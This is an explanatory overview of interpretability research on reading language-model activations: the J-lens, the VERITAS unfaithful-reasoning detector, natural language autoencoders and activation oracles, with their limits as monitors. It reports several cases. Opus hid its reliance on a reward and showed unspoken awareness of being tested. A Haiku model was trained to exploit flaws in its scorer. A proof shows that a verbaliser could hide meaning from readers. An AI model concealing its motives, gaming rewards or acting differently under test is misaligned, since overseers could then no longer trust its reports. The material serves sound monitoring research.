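*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects reviews that Anthropic invited from several outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They also list differences between transformers and the brain. Signals in the brain circulate in loops that keep a thought active, but a transformer has no such loops within a run.

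Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, which the first draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper had not tested. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation followed the mixture. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it settled close to one country or the other. Although about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, only around six words from a list of unrelated words were present at a time. Dehaene and Naccache think these results suggest that the system has limited capacity, but not necessarily the same limits as a person's.

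Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Hoel was more critical, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also found no clear division into early, workspace and late layers when applying Anthropic's code to open models. This doesn't contradict Nanda's replication, since swaps could work in a model whose layers have no sharp boundaries. Hoel also objects that the older logit lens already shows much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree that it does, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

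Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the experiments don't show whether Claude can have experiences. The swaps would be just as useful for explaining answers even if the comparison with the brain were wrong.

### Using the J-lens to detect unfaithful reasoning

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS on the J-lens. It compares faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question:

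1. Divide each text into five equal phases and average the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, separately for each phase and layer.
2. Subtract the average for unfaithful texts from the average for faithful ones.
3. Find the five tokens whose J-lens vectors best match each difference. These "anchors" include "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. For a new text, measure how strongly its activations match the anchors, where in the text and network they do so, and how this changes from phase to phase and layer to layer.
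5. Feed these measurements into a simple classifier.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. These results use activations from Qwen3-4B.

| Questions | Language model judging the text | Probe on activations | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with misleading hints (BonaFide) | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
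| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| Hard biology (HLE-Bio) | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.641 |

VERITAS averaged 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as the 0.749 with Qwen3. When Wang, He and colleagues applied an unchanged detector to a different set of questions, it kept 88–90% of its accuracy. The margin over chance is smaller than this suggests, because random guessing would keep about 69%.

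VERITAS is a useful classifier, but it provides less evidence about the origin of unfaithful reasoning than the paper suggests. Most of the texts were written by other models and then given to Qwen3 and Llama, so the activations show how these two models process finished text, not how it was produced. On the questions with hints, a text counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, which can be checked from the text alone. The judge's score of 0.581 on those questions may therefore mainly reflect the limited reading ability of a 7-billion-parameter model.

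### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single tokens can't easily express a thought such as "the user may not be a native speaker". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models. The activation verbaliser describes an activation in a short paragraph, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone.

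The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser's prompt contains a request to describe a vector and a placeholder token. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, scaled to a suitable length, and the verbaliser generates a description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

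If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \right].$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

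where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 lists the features of a text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.3 to 0.4. This training also teaches the verbaliser to write Claude's guesses about what a model would be computing, which may not match what the model computed.

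Joint training then repeats these steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning to make descriptions with a small error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start.
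5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The descriptions also became better at revealing facts the researchers already knew, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

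### From a rabbit to a mouse

To test whether a description corresponds to something the model uses, the researchers edited the description and measured the effect on the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line about a starving rabbit. The verbaliser's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two vectors as a direction to add to Opus's activation.

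With enough of this direction added, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though a similar replacement worked on the older Haiku 3.5.

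Adding a vector for "mouse" might make any model say "mouse", even one that hadn't planned to. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers bring a penalty, the resulting vector made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't name an answer. However, Opus's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate through the public version of the model.

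Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers the weaker reading that the added vector acts much like a new instruction in the prompt. On either reading, the state affects the choice, but the experiment can't show that the state is a belief.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

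Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the verbaliser to investigate why early versions sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka. Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

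In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the verbaliser, Opus had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph supported this account.

The researchers also looked for cases where Opus suspected a test but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any sampled token showed awareness of being tested. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Opus never wrote about being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the rate would also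 fall if the state represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The results show that the descriptions track something about tests, but not that Opus believes it is being tested.

### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were accurate more often than names and quotations were. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

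The researchers checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, translating it into French or shuffling its points reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the description's ordinary meaning. Deleting true claims one at a time damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to tell whether any particular claim was true.

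If a verbaliser invents facts about the input, a reader can check them against the transcript. The same verbaliser may produce an equally confident claim that the model is planning to deceive someone, but the transcript may contain nothing to check that claim against.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name. The oracle is a copy of the monitored model with a small add-on to its weights. Its prompt contains the question and a placeholder. If $r$ is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder after its second layer, the program replaces it with

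$$r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which adds the activation $h$ at a matching length. The oracle then writes its answer.

Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know. For instance, they give a model a hidden instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to identify the topic from an activation taken later in the conversation. They also train oracles to answer yes/no questions and to predict the tokens around the activation.

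Because an oracle answers a specific question, it is more convenient than a verbaliser for testing one suspicion, but its answer may draw on the question's wording instead of the model's internal state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle produced a made-up marketing rationale when they asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks.

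Training on known answers can also leave blind spots. Some oracles had first learned to reproduce the text before an activation, and on one test they kept doing that instead of answering the question. Researchers also can't directly train an oracle on hidden intentions they can't identify. The oracle has to generalise from easier questions, and a wrong "no" looks the same as a correct one. Verbalisers can have blind spots too, because a model might have a secret trigger for bad behaviour that it can't put into words. The choice of layer also matters. In one experiment, a verbaliser for a layer just before the middle of the network revealed why a model behaved strangely, while one for a later layer mentioned only the individual behaviours.

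### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The reconstructor needs a description that picks out the right activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that such a description need not explain what the activation does. For example, a description might read "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second half could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction score.

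Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general point. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible rule for rewriting texts, such as exchanging "peach" and "apple" everywhere. Suppose the verbaliser applies the rule to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Then

$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}.$$

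The reconstructions and their score stay the same, but a person would now read "apple" wherever the model represents a peach. This is equivalent to the shifted Catalan program paired with a second program that subtracts the 10.

The proof doesn't show that real verbalisers do this, and the paraphrasing tests suggest that Anthropic's mostly don't. But a good score doesn't guarantee that a verbaliser's descriptions are plausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who warm-started a verbaliser on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard version.

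Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions, using verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and about 95 conversations for each. A language model wrote one true account of each conversation and eight false ones that changed one or two details, and a judge had to pick out the true one. Some true accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured the gain over a judge that reads evidence from the wrong conversation. For example, if that judge scores 0.60 and a judge with the right evidence scores 0.65, the gain is 12.5%, because 0.05 is one eighth of the 0.40 between 0.60 and a perfect 1.

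| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 92–100% |
| The verbaliser's description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| The logit lens's list | At most 7% |

Matching a description to the conversation it came from was much easier. Other automatic readers of Qwen's descriptions and activations achieved gains of 58% to 74% on that task. The descriptions convey the subject well but lose most of the details, as one might expect when training does not require the verbaliser to rule out similar but false accounts.

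### When a tool can know more than a careful reader

Reading the transcript fully answers some questions, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. A description of an activation cannot contain more information about such a fact than the transcript does, for the same reason that a probe cannot, so a person who has the transcript should read it instead.

Other questions depend on the model's weights as well as the text, such as whether the model learned a hidden goal in training or whether a hint caused its answer. A tool can provide more information about these questions than the transcript does, because the activations may contain information about the weights that doesn't appear in the transcript. Someone who could calculate every activation from the weights and the text would learn nothing new from the tool, but people can't do that by reading.

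Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint to test whether it had caused the answer. The models answered without writing any reasoning. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the verbalisers' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Judges who read these descriptions, or the output of the logit lens or an oracle, recovered little of the effect, so most of the information was lost when the tools turned the activations into text.

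The Russian replies are a better example than the spider of a tool revealing something that isn't in the transcript, because the descriptions led to a cause that the researchers later found in the training data. Anyone who reads the spider question can work out which animal it describes. The J-lens shows that the model also inferred this, and the swap shows that it used the result.

A verbaliser's description can also contain more than it read from the activation. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it may take only the subject of a conversation from the activation and infer the rest. Given an activation about an affair, a shutdown and an AI assistant, it might guess that the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that a single activation gives the verbaliser less to work with than the whole transcript would, and that an unprompted claim is stronger evidence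 than an answer to a leading question. Some risk remains even with both points taken into account.

Their own auditing experiment shows another way this could happen. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, partly by training it on text about a made-up Oxford study of those flaws. An AI auditor with a verbaliser could find this cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it had also been trained on text about the study. When it described an activation from a recipe with suspiciously added chocolate, the information about the study could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own training.

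### Independent checks

Each way of going wrong needs a different check.

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The tool invents facts about the input | Compare its claims with the transcript, and see whether they recur at neighbouring tokens |
| It infers a claim from the subject | Give it activations from similar conversations in which the claim is false, and see what another model infers from the transcript alone |
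| It draws on its own training | Use a verbaliser built from a version of the model without the relevant training |
| The state it describes has no effect on the answer | Change the state in the original model and see whether the output changes as the description predicts |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this advice works best for ordinary behaviour and worst for hidden goals, where nobody knows the right answer. A description can still help there if it predicts something a reader of the transcript would not expect. The "remove tag" met this standard by predicting that CodeLlama would lose track of the second pill. Likewise, a verbaliser's claim that a model is hiding a goal should include a prediction of a new situation in which the model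 will act on that goal, which researchers can then test.
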